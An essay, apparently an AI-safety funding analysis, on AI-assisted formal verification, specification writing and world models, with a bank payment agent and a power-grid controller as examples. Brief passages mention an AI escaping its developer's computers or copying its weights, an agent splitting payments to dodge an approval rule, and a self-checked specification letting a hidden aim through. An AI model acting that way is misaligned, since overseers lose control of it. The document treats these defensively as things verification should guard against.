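A prover trained on single theorems doesn't help much with the rest of a verification project. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by a researcher at the formal-methods company Galois, describes trying such provers in 2025 and getting no real use out of them. Besides proving given theorems, the researcher had to work out which concepts the theory needed, express them in Lean, break large theorems into smaller ones and find out why Lean had rejected something. Claude Code, a general programming agent, could do some of this work. But it often got stuck on changes that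 affected many parts of the project, such as redefining a basic type, and the researcher thought the work had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. More than 60 percent of the resulting code consisted of definitions, and Lean cannot check whether a definition captures what its author meant.

These difficulties made verified software rare. CompCert, a verified C compiler, needed eight lines of proof for each line of code, and seL4 needed nearly three times as many. Kleppmann estimates that seL4 took half a person-day per line of code and guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. For most software, bugs were expected to cost less than proofs, and users bore much of the cost of bugs anyway.

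### From fuzz tests to theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project that avoided part of this work by starting from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. To fuzz a library, someone first writes an entry point, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions.

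Whoever writes such a test is in effect claiming that no input will make it fail. Anthropic and Theorem turned that claim into a theorem. In outline, for a compiled program *b*:

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB, } \mathrm{run}(b, x) \text{ exits normally}$$

Exiting normally means no crash, no memory-safety error (such as writing past the end of a buffer) and no failed assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code). The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs cover 239 entry points in the 123 libraries, and the work took a few weeks.

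The existing tests supplied the specifications, so nobody had to write 239 of them from scratch. Theorem had taken a similar shortcut in an earlier project, *lf-lean*. AI models translated Rocq code into Lean, and a tool automatically derived from each piece of source code a theorem that any valid translation had to satisfy.

In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), a typical compiled program had about 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. At the seL4 team's pace, all 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, the comparison overstates Claude's achievement, this time also because the seL4 proof showed that the kernel does what its specification describes, which is much more than showing that it doesn't crash.

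Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a news report in Russian. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude also wrote patches. A proof that depends on a patch applies only to the patched code, so it doesn't protect people who still run the old version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications that Claude failed to prove.

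Every theorem in the project comes with conditions:

| Condition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Programs compiled for RISC-V processors | versions for x86 and ARM, which most people use |
| A mathematical model of Linux and the processor | differences between the model and real Linux or real hardware |
| A single thread | errors that arise when several threads use the same memory |
| Static linking, with all library code in one file | libraries that the system loads when a program starts |
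| Inputs under 64 MB and a fixed memory budget | larger inputs and other memory limits |
| 239 entry points | code that the tests never reach, and other ways of calling the libraries |

A mistake in C source code that causes an overflow on RISC-V will often cause one on x86 too. So the proofs are good evidence about the versions of these libraries that people run, but they don't guarantee anything about those versions.

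### Stronger properties than not crashing

A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A post on kirancodes.me quotes a stronger theorem about lean-zip, a compression program verified in Lean. Under this theorem, compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. The guarantee is useful, but a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy it. Claude proved a more demanding property of the zlib code in the Linux kernel, that it follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format.

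Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows CPython's semantics. Since Python has no official semantics, the proof is only as good as the researchers' formal account of what CPython does. To check that account, they ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases.

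Other developers have used formalization mainly to find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude formalize one of Anthropic's software packages, and a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this good news but add that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have a stake in the answer. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but isn't reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean so many different things.

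### Zellic's x86 proof

Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about a program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026) believes it is the first published proof to cover a complete run of an x86 program that uses glibc, the C library on most Linux systems (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

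Both teams work on compiled programs, not source code. This makes the proofs longer but shrinks the trusted base, because nobody has to trust the compiler. Leip also argues that checking what must still be trusted is manageable. People have to examine the checker and the processor model only once for all programs, the statement about each program is far shorter than its proof, and nobody needs to read the proofs.

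The x86 proof was much harder to produce than a RISC-V one would have been. Even a very simple program runs a lot of glibc code before its own first instruction, about ten times as many distinct instructions as with the simpler library in Anthropic's project. One of the functions glibc calls at this stage is `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. The simpler library's RISC-V version has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The version glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it is optimised for speed.

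Zellic's theorem also assumes one particular processor model, a single thread, an operating system that doesn't refuse requests for memory, and no outside interference with the program. It allows the program to crash during start-up, but guarantees that any run that gets past start-up ends in a specified way. The project had started only in mid-September, so the RISC-V restriction may not last long. But Zellic's first release demonstrates a method on only a few statements, and nobody can yet tell from it what it would take to verify 123 libraries on x86.

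### &Truth and its hundredfold speed-ups

The day before Zellic's announcement, &Truth announced $70 million in seed funding. Kim (2026) reports in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that the company wants to check code in many programming languages against formal requirements and produce proofs that outsiders can inspect. It is building on Lean and plans to open-source its basic libraries.

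&Truth says that AI speeds up formal verification by a factor of at least 100, and that its own automation adds another factor of 100. The combined factor of 10,000 would have cut seL4's 20 person-years to about four hours. Its announcement included no benchmark results. Anthropic and Theorem's project can't confirm the figure either. It produced 239 theorems in a few weeks, about one kind of property, but no human team has proved the same theorems for comparison. People can also misjudge speed-ups badly. Galois recalls an experiment by the evaluation group METR in which programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. That was in 2025, with much weaker models, but the lesson about self-reported gains still applies.

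&Truth, a public benefit corporation, says it raised money from venture capital and from leaders in AI safety, whom it has not named. If so, some people who care about safety have decided that commercial verification is worth funding. Their money counts toward *R*, the resources a field already has, whatever their motives.

### Verifying code and verifying a model

Now suppose that someone verifies the program that runs a large language model. The program takes the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and combines them with the user's prompt to calculate an answer. In Lean, a theorem that it never crashes might look like this:

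```lean
theorem never_crashes (weights : Weights) (prompt : Prompt) :
    ∃ answer, run weights prompt = some answer
```

This means that the program returns some answer for any weights and any prompt. The theorem therefore holds for a model trained with great care, a model trained to deceive its users, and a model with random weights, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. The same is true of a much stronger theorem, that the program does all of its arithmetic correctly.

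To establish anything about a particular model's behaviour, a proof has to use that model's weights. This is possible for small networks. Take a toy network with one input *x*, whose output is

$$f(x) = 2\max(0, x-1) - \max(0, x-3)$$

and suppose *x* is always between 0 and 4. The first maximum then lies between 0 and 3, and the second between 0 and 1. So the output is at least 2 × 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 × 3 − 0 = 6. This is a valid proof that the output never exceeds 6. But the true range is 0 to 5, so the method can't show that the output is never negative, although it never is. The bounds are loose because the method treats the two maxima as if they could vary independently, and the looseness tends to build up from layer to layer. More careful methods give tighter bounds but need more computation.

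A better prover might extend such methods to larger networks, but it would not supply the statement to prove. It is easy to write down "the output never exceeds 6" but hard to write down "the answer never helps anyone make a pathogen." In the commercial projects so far, developers could take their specifications from an existing fuzz test, published standard or older program. A language model that answers open-ended questions has no older program to match, so somebody has to write the requirements.

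A more practical option is to verify a small conventional program that stands between the model and whatever it can affect. In the bank example, if an AI agent manages a customer's money through `withdraw`, the theorem about overdrafts holds for every request the agent makes, and nobody needs to understand the agent's weights. But the agent could still send the customer's whole balance to a fraudster. To prevent this, the bank would need a program that recognises fraudsters, and the proof would need a description of the world outside the bank.

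### How much of AI safety is secure software?

One could reply that secure software is a large part of what people want from AI safety. An AI system that tries to escape its developer's computers, copy its own weights or take over other machines usually has to get through software, as does a criminal who uses AI for hacking or a spy who wants to steal the weights. If a proof's assumptions hold, it can rule out a type of flaw no matter how clever the attacker is. This protection also works without anyone knowing what the model is trying to do, which is useful if researchers can't reliably find out. ARIA's safety programme also funds cybersecurity projects.

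The need is also urgent, because AI finds flaws much faster than people can deal with them. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software within six months, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to the software's developers and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. People who patch flaws one at a time may never catch up, whereas a proof rules out all flaws of a given type at once, including those nobody has found.

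How much protection this buys depends on how much of the software is covered. Suppose that an attacker can get in through any one of 20 libraries, and that each has a 10 percent chance of containing a usable flaw (invented numbers, and the chances are independent). The risk of a break-in is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

If proofs make half of the libraries safe, the risk is still 65 percent. Verifying the first library lowers the risk by a little over one percentage point, while verifying the last lowers it by ten. Funders usually assume the opposite, a logarithmic pattern in which early work is worth the most. A funder who pays for proofs about a few scattered libraries may get little for the money, and would do better to verify all of one important system, such as the software that isolates an AI agent from the rest of a data centre.

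One good objection to treating secure software as most of the goal is that attackers don't always need a memory error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break a program's implicit rules, such as a website showing one customer another customer's files. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools can detect. A theorem about crashes would not exclude them unless someone had written the rule into the code as an assertion, and for many programs nobody has written the rules down.

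AI systems can also do harm without breaking into anything. A company may give an agent a valid password and permission to change its records, and the agent may then make disastrous changes. A chatbot may talk a user into something dangerous, or give a competent answer to someone planning an attack. In these cases all the software works as its programmers intended. Their share of the total danger is a matter of judgement, and it probably grows as people give AI systems more authority.

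Secure software may not need safety funding, even if it is most of AI safety, because companies have their own reasons to pay for it. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, argues that once AI has made programs very fast to write, the remaining gains for business will come from making sure they are correct. Funding gaps are most likely in open-source code that many companies use but none owns. A modest grant could pay people to review AI-written patches for that code and get them installed, so that the proofs apply to the software people run.

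## Specifications: stating what should be proved

The no-crash proofs of October 2026 took their specifications from existing fuzz tests. Most of what people want from an AI system has no such test, so somebody has to write the requirement down. The third premise of the redundancy argument is that this work also has funders or will soon become cheap. That is close to true for small programs, but much less true for limits on harm to people, where it isn't clear what the requirement should be.

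### Four requirements for one payment agent

Suppose the bank lets an AI agent make payments for customers, and every payment goes through a program called `pay`. The easiest requirement to write is the one from the fuzz tests, that `pay` exits normally on every request. This requirement could apply to almost any program, so one can write it without knowing what `pay` is for.

Functional correctness is harder because it means that the program gives the right result. Let `pay` take the balances of the payer and the payee and return their new balances. In Lean:

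```lean
theorem pay_correct (payer payee amount : Nat) (h : amount ≤ payer) :
    ∃ a b, pay payer payee amount = some (a, b) ∧
      a + amount = payer ∧ b = payee + amount
```

According to the theorem, if the payer has enough money, the payment goes through, the payer's balance falls by the amount and the payee's balance rises by the amount. But the theorem doesn't exclude payments from an account to itself. If a customer with 100 in an account pays 50 from that account into itself, the theorem requires `pay` to return 50 and 150. If the bank's computer stores the second number last, the account ends up with 150, and the customer has wrongly gained 50.

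The bank also has policies of its own, for example that two employees must approve any payment over £10,000. For every payment *p* that the agent makes:

$$\text{amount}(p) > 10{,}000 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{number of approvers}(p) \ge 2$$

An agent could satisfy this by splitting £15,000 into two payments of £7,500. To prevent that, the bank must decide whether to add up payments to the same person, and over how many days. These questions are tedious, but the bank can answer them because it sets the policy.

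Finally, the bank wants the agent not to harm its customers. Let *W* stand for how well off a customer is. A first attempt might be:

$$\Pr\left(W_{\text{baseline}} - W_{\text{agent}} > h\right) \le \varepsilon$$

In words, the chance that the agent leaves a customer more than *h* worse off than some baseline must be at most *ε*. Nobody can prove anything about this formula until someone has specified *W*, the baseline, *h* and *ε*, even though it looks as precise as the others.

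### Which harms, compared with what, and how often

*W* has to include lost money, but the agent could also reveal a customer's debts to a relative or lock someone out of their account for a week. The bank would need a common scale for these harms and would have to decide whether to count harm to non-customers. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The definition is sensible, but someone still has to decide which risks are unacceptable.

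The baseline is harder to specify. According to *Counterfactual harm* (2022), the most widely accepted account of harm compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had not acted. Ammann uses the same baseline in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of ARIA's safety programme, which gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. By this standard, an agent that refuses every payment is perfectly safe, even if a customer loses their home because the rent wasn't paid. *Counterfactual harm* therefore suggests comparing with a chosen default action or policy instead. If the default is what a careful bank clerk would have done, refusing to pay the rent counts as harm, but the specification must then formally describe what a careful clerk would do.

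Some cases are difficult for any simple comparison. Suppose the agent pays a customer's savings to a fraudster in the morning, and a second fraudster would otherwise have emptied the account that afternoon. The customer ends up equally poor either way, so the comparison shows no harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) discusses two-step definitions, which require that an event cause some state of affairs and that this state be bad for the person. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest comparing with a default utility, meaning how well off the person would normally be. Under their definition the morning payment can count as harm, but somebody must decide what is normal for that customer.

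The specification must also set the probability *ε*. If the bank makes 10 million payments a day and *ε* is one in a million, the specification allows ten harmful payments a day on average. If it limits only the average over all customers, all ten could fall on a group that makes 1 percent of the payments, raising that group's risk to one in 10,000. A specification could instead limit expected harm, which *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines formally, but this treats 10,000 people losing £1 each as equivalent to one person losing £10,000.

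### Statements that miss their meaning

Formal statements can be wrong even in mathematics, where people agree on what they want to prove. In the Xena post of November 2026, Buzzard gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> is not equal to *c*<sup>n</sup>. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but its natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

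Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, since a false statement has no proof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can still be proved. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification. They also tested 182 cases in which a program's formal contract did not match its English description, and the Dafny verifier accepted all 182.

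Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the one readers expect. About 38 of OpenAI's 290 Lean formalizations leave out the paper's main theorem. Buzzard's example is a paper about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume it did.

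Long definitions make a statement harder to check. The statement of Axiom's theorem on finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some of these define the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the classification, and by mid-November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That reasoning suits a classification, since a wrong definition would probably have made the list of groups wrong and the theorem false. But a proof would be poor evidence that a safety theorem is stated correctly, because the easiest safety theorems to prove are often the ones that require too little of the system.

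In security software, such an error can survive both a proof and some tests. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote verified code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. One routine always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The prover had established that the code would run without errors, and the smallest version passed its tests. Only testing the larger versions against known correct answers exposed the mistake.

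### How well AI writes specifications

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper, addresses the general problem of turning what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. Intent formalization differs from autoformalization because the user's request is usually incomplete. For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that repeats, which gives 1, 3, 4. Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, so researchers need indirect measures of quality.

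Lahiri recommends checking that a specification is sound, meaning it accepts correct results, and complete, meaning it rejects incorrect ones. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies both checks to 189 programming tasks in Lean. One task is to remove the item at a given position from a list. The precondition, which states the allowed inputs, is that the position lies within the list. The postcondition, which states the required output, is that the list is one item shorter, earlier items stay where they are and later ones move forward one place. If the task is to remove the 3 from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, a good specification accepts 1, 2, 4, 5 and rejects both 1, 2, 4 and 1, 2, 4, 4.

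OpenAI's o3 was the best model in VERINA's first evaluation, and just over half of its specifications were sound and complete. In October 2026, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Specifications*, tested four newer models. A month later, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, reported much higher scores. These are the results with one attempt per task and no test cases in the prompt:

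| Published | Model | Sound and complete | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 52.3% | Ye and colleagues |
| October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.3% to 63.5% | Allaham and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| November 2026 | AuXSpec, 27 billion parameters | 84.5% | Wang and colleagues |

AuXSpec's score rises to 91.9 percent when the prompt includes test cases. The same model scored 7.2 percent before its special training, without test cases in the prompt.

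A Lean specification may contain a phrase such as "for every number", which a computer can't check by trying every number. Wang and colleagues therefore pair each postcondition with a second version that a computer can run, and a theorem in Lean states that the two versions agree. Test cases for the second version then provide an easily computed training reward, much as Lean's proof checking does for provers. But both versions can contain the same misunderstanding, so the specification can be wrong even though the theorem holds. Experts found nine such errors in 300 test problems. They also reviewed 100 specifications that the trained models had written and the automatic checks had accepted, and found ten that were wrong about which inputs to allow.

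*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a second benchmark, is stricter. It contains 161 programming problems with specifications written by people. For each problem, a model must write its own specification without seeing the human one, prove the two equivalent, and then write a program and prove it correct. In May 2025 the best systems did this for one problem.

A year later, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) got up to 59 out of 161 with newer models, better tools and more time. It also found that 80 of the 161 human specifications were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted every one of these findings. The annotators had spent about 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing it. In 15 cases they had written "and" where they needed "if". For example, they might need "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest item". If they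 instead write "the list isn't empty and the result is its largest item", no program can meet the specification when the list is empty.

Sosso and colleagues then let each model prove its programs against its own specification. They set aside four problems that were impossible for other reasons, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 151 of the remaining 157 CLEVER problems, or 96.2 percent. This figure relies on the AI agent's judgment that each specification was a fair reading of the problem, although the researchers inspected Claude's work.

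Real software is much harder than these short exercises. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Without a formal specification, Claude resolved 85 percent of them, judging by the projects' tests. With a correct specification it resolved 95 percent, partly because the specification showed which functions to change. When Claude had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. In a separate trial, a panel of AI auditors passed only 56 percent of its specifications. Most of the rejected ones described some functions correctly but left out others that the fix also needed. The probability *s* that a specification captures what people need is high for a short function and not much above a half for a change to a large program.

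### Who pays for specifications of code and policy

Several companies already work on specifications for code. Microsoft's *Trusted AI Assisted Programming* project derives formal specifications from informal requirements. Staff at Amazon's AWS AI Labs helped build SWE-Proof, and the startup Emergence AI ran the tests by Allaham and colleagues. Outside these companies, Swiss public research funds supported AuXSpec, and the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a blockchain, partly funded the audit of CLEVER. Three of the six people behind claimcheck were fellows of Apart, an AI safety organisation, so AI safety funding also already supports some of this research.

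Specifying company policies has an obvious commercial use because businesses want AI agents that spend money or handle records to follow their rules. In *Return of the Theorem*, a talk from Leibniz Labs, Meijer (2026) cites agents that leaked data or made unauthorised purchases. Meijer proposes that an agent should have to prove every action safe before carrying it out, using rules written in logic and an automatic solver. For the payment agent, the solver would check each payment against the two-approver rule and block it if the proof failed. The agent could reason in any way, but someone at the bank would still have to notice that it could get around the rule by splitting payments.

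Premise 3 therefore holds fairly well for code and has some support for company policy. Funding another general tool to write specifications for short functions would probably add little. Specifications for large existing programs look like a better use of the money, since models still write them poorly. However, companies also have strong reasons to solve that problem.

### Whether better models will write the rest

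One objection to spending more on specifications is that better models will soon write the difficult ones too, and there is good evidence for this. Human annotators got about half of CLEVER's specifications wrong. With a page or so of guidance, Claude identified errors in only two of its own. The best score on VERINA rose by more than 30 points in eighteen months, and models stronger than those tested were already available by December 2026. It would be rash to assume that people will remain better than AI at writing specifications for ordinary code.

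However, part of the difficulty comes from ambiguous descriptions rather than a lack of skill. In 13 of CLEVER's problems, the human specification was sound, but the models kept producing other reasonable readings of the same description. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list every admissible reading of the 105 problems it had not yet matched. Only 15 of its 290 candidates were equivalent to the human version, and each of the others might have been what some user wanted. A more intelligent model could make a better list, but it would still need to find out which reading the user meant.

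An AI tool could ask the developer what the code should do. In one experiment that Lahiri describes, a tool called TiCoder generated several programs, found inputs on which they disagreed, and asked the developer which output was right. With its help, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 percent of the time, up from 40 percent without it. Allaham and colleagues got less encouraging results when they let an AI agent ask up to ten questions of a simulated developer who knew the reference answer. GPT-5.6's score rose from 59.3 to 65.6 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 60.3 to 56.1 percent, and neither change was statistically clear.

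Someone also has to check the resulting specification. Claimcheck automates some of this. One model translates the specification back into English without seeing the original request, so it can't repeat what the user wanted. A second model compares the translation with the request. Averaged over faithful and faulty specifications, Claimcheck was right 88 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the formal language, compared with 80 to 84 percent for a single model that saw both the request and the specification at once. An error rate of around one in ten is tolerable for a first check, but not for a bank's only check. Ammann notes that as AI does more of the proving, trust concentrates in specifications and assumptions, so people must examine them carefully. If an agent writes the specification meant to restrain it, and a copy of that agent checks the specification, a shared mistake or hidden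 aim could pass through every stage, and the kernel would accept the proof.

### Deciding what risk is acceptable

Even a perfect translator could not formally specify harm until someone decided what risk to accept. A model might predict what the bank's customers would say, but the bank would still need their consent or some other legitimate way to decide. Customers would also disagree. Those who have lost money to fraud may want the agent to hold any doubtful payment, while a small business may prefer occasional losses to constant delays.

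ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme offered £3.4 million for research on "sociotechnical integration", including ways for representative groups to deliberate and decide on safety specifications and acceptable risk thresholds. ARIA is funding six teams from fields such as economics, law and practical philosophy. For comparison, the verification startup &Truth raised $70 million in a single round. One public call of this size is weak evidence that specifications of harm already have enough funding.

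The work starts with elicitation, which means helping people state aims they have never had to put into words. Ammann wants tools that let people move between an informal aim and a formal draft, and show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. For the payment agent, a tool could show customers the unpaid rent case before they settled on "do nothing" as the baseline. Many people could say whether the agent should have held back a particular payment, though few can say whether they prefer a risk of one in 100,000 to one in a million.

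The answers then need to be combined. Ammann proposes deliberation between the people affected, together with quantitative bargaining solutions, which are mathematical rules for choosing a compromise. The best-known rule is John Nash's. It takes each group's benefit compared with having no agreement, multiplies the benefits together and chooses the option with the largest product. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which having no agreement means having no payment agent:

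| Highest acceptable chance of a harmful payment | Benefit to businesses | Benefit to customers at risk of fraud | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 30 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Adding up the benefits favours the loosest limit, Nash's rule favours the middle one, and the customers at risk would choose the strictest. Nash's rule doesn't require a common unit for the two groups' benefits, because doubling all the numbers in one column leaves the ranking by product unchanged. But it gives more weight to a group that would do better without a deal, because it measures benefits relative to what each group would get if talks failed. Whether that is fair is a political question, and the bank needs an answer before it can replace *ε* with a number.

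## World models: describing what the AI system acts on

Even after the bank has chosen a value for *ε*, nobody can tell from the payment program alone whether the agent stays below it. Whether a payment harms a customer depends on who receives the money and which bills are due that week. The program doesn't contain this information, so a proof that the agent is safe has to take it from a world model.

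A world model that supports a proof must predict well and also have explicit states and dynamics, meaning that it lists the quantities that matter and gives a rule for how they change. If a model of a power grid leaves out frequency, for example, nobody can use it to state a limit on frequency. The model must also specify its uncertainty, including the conditions under which it stops applying. People must be able to read it, because a proof assistant cannot detect that an equation describes the wrong grid.

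Large systems also need models that let results about the parts be combined into a result about the whole. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) does this for controllers by training a neural network for each simple task, along with a certificate that bounds the probability of failure, and combining these into a guarantee for the whole job. In the simplest case, if each of three steps fails at most 1 percent of the time, the job fails at most 3 percent of the time.

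The model doesn't have to predict everything. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people's behavior as nondeterministic. The model lists everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the proof must cover every possibility. This keeps the model readable, but it can make the requirement impossible to prove. For example, if the bank's customers might do anything, the proof must cover a customer who tells the agent to pay a fraudster.

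### A grid controller and its certificate

A power grid is a good example because engineers understand the physics well. Grids run at a nominal frequency of 50 or 60 hertz (cycles per second). When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) states that deviations of more than 0.5 hertz can make protective equipment disconnect parts of the grid and, in severe cases, cause a system-wide blackout.

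Let *f* be the deviation from the nominal frequency. A very simple world model is

$$M\,\frac{df}{dt} = u - d - D f$$

Here *u* is the power that the controller adds, *d* is the excess of demand over supply, *M* is the inertia of the spinning generators, and *D* measures how strongly existing equipment pushes the frequency back. This example uses invented values of 200 megawatt-seconds per hertz for *M* and 100 megawatts per hertz for *D*. It also assumes that *d* never exceeds 300 megawatts in either direction, and that the controller can instantly add or remove up to 250 megawatts using a large set of batteries.

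To prove that *f* stays between −0.5 and 0.5, engineers can use a barrier function, a formula that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside:

$$h(f) = 0.5^2 - f^2$$

The controller must always act so that

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -h$$

This lets *h* shrink, but more and more slowly as it nears zero, so it can never become negative. At a deviation of −0.2 hertz, the rule allows the frequency to fall by up to about 0.53 hertz per second. At −0.4 hertz, it allows up to 0.11, and at −0.5, it doesn't allow the frequency to fall any further.

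It remains to check that the controller always has enough power to obey. When demand is 300 megawatts too high and the frequency is low, a little algebra shows that the controller needs 300 − 25/|*f*| megawatts. The need is greatest at the edge of the band, where it is exactly 250. So the frequency never leaves the band, whatever demand does within its limit and however long the grid runs. The barrier function is the certificate, and anyone can check it in a few lines. (A Lyapunov function is a similar certificate, usually for showing that a system settles down to a resting state.)

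The controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. A filter passes the controller's commands through unchanged if they satisfy the inequality, and otherwise changes them just enough to satisfy it.

The theorem depends on the figure of 300 megawatts. If a power station supplying 400 megawatts fails while the frequency is exactly normal, the frequency leaves the band after 0.8 seconds, even if the batteries respond immediately at full power. The proof has no error, but its assumption about demand is false.

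Albustami and colleagues applied the same kind of barrier to much more realistic models, which include the network and each generator's control equipment. They write that engineers currently check grid controllers almost exclusively by simulating a handful of scenarios. The researchers instead calculated a region guaranteed to contain every state the modelled grid could reach. They tested a standard network with 39 connection points and ten generators, in which demand rose by 2 percent and could differ from its forecast by about 1 percent. Every generator's frequency stayed at least 0.4 hertz inside the limits over 2.5 seconds. The calculation took about eight minutes.

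They report three limitations. In a smaller network, the loss of a generator pushed the frequency out of the band even with the filter on, because the filter wasn't allowed to change generation enough. The theory also leaves out some abrupt behaviour of real equipment, such as valves hitting their limits. Preliminary tests on a network with 140 connection points did not finish in a practical amount of time.

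A second group made its filter simpler to install. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, start from an ideal filter that provably keeps the frequency within limits but needs data from the whole grid. They replace it with small filters at each inverter (the device that connects solar panels or batteries to the grid), which use only local measurements. They then bound how far the practical version can stray from the ideal one, given measurement errors and changes in demand. The theorem uses a simplified model of the grid, and they tested the filters on a far more detailed simulation. The practical version's guarantee is weaker than the ideal filter's, but it includes a calculated estimate of how far the frequency might exceed its limits.

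### What companies call world models

AI companies usually use "world model" to mean a neural network trained on video and other recordings to predict or generate what comes next. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes one that works with text, images, video and 3D scenes. The model can generate up to a minute of high-resolution video, reconstruct a real place from photographs and help build simulations for training robots.

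Investors have put a lot of money into world models in 2026. In September, the chip company AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B*). World Labs expects the deal to close by the end of the year (World Labs, 2026). The startup Odyssey raised $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). Its backers include Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD (The Irish Times, 2026, *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*). Psibot, a Shanghai company that builds world models for robots, reached a valuation of $1.48 billion (Dina, 2026, *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'*). Yann LeCun, who considers large language models a dead end, left Meta to build world models at a startup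 called AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

These models have little in common with the grid equation:

| What a proof needs | Simple grid model | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| States and dynamics | frequency, power and one equation | numbers inside a network, with no agreed meaning |
| Stated uncertainty | excess demand of at most 300 megawatts | usually an average error on test data |
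| Parts that compose | a new generator adds its own equation | usually more training for the whole network |
| A form people can audit | an engineer can check every term | people can mostly just look at the output |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5. At level 0, there is no world model. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4, someone has proved that it agrees with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the proof holds in every possible world.

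The lack of error bounds matters most. Suppose a company tests a learned model on 10,000 random predictions and finds no serious error. With 95 percent confidence, the true error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A controller that uses the model 50 times a second could still get a serious error about once a minute. The bound also holds only for situations like those in the test, and a model trained on ordinary days may have had no examples of a power station failing.

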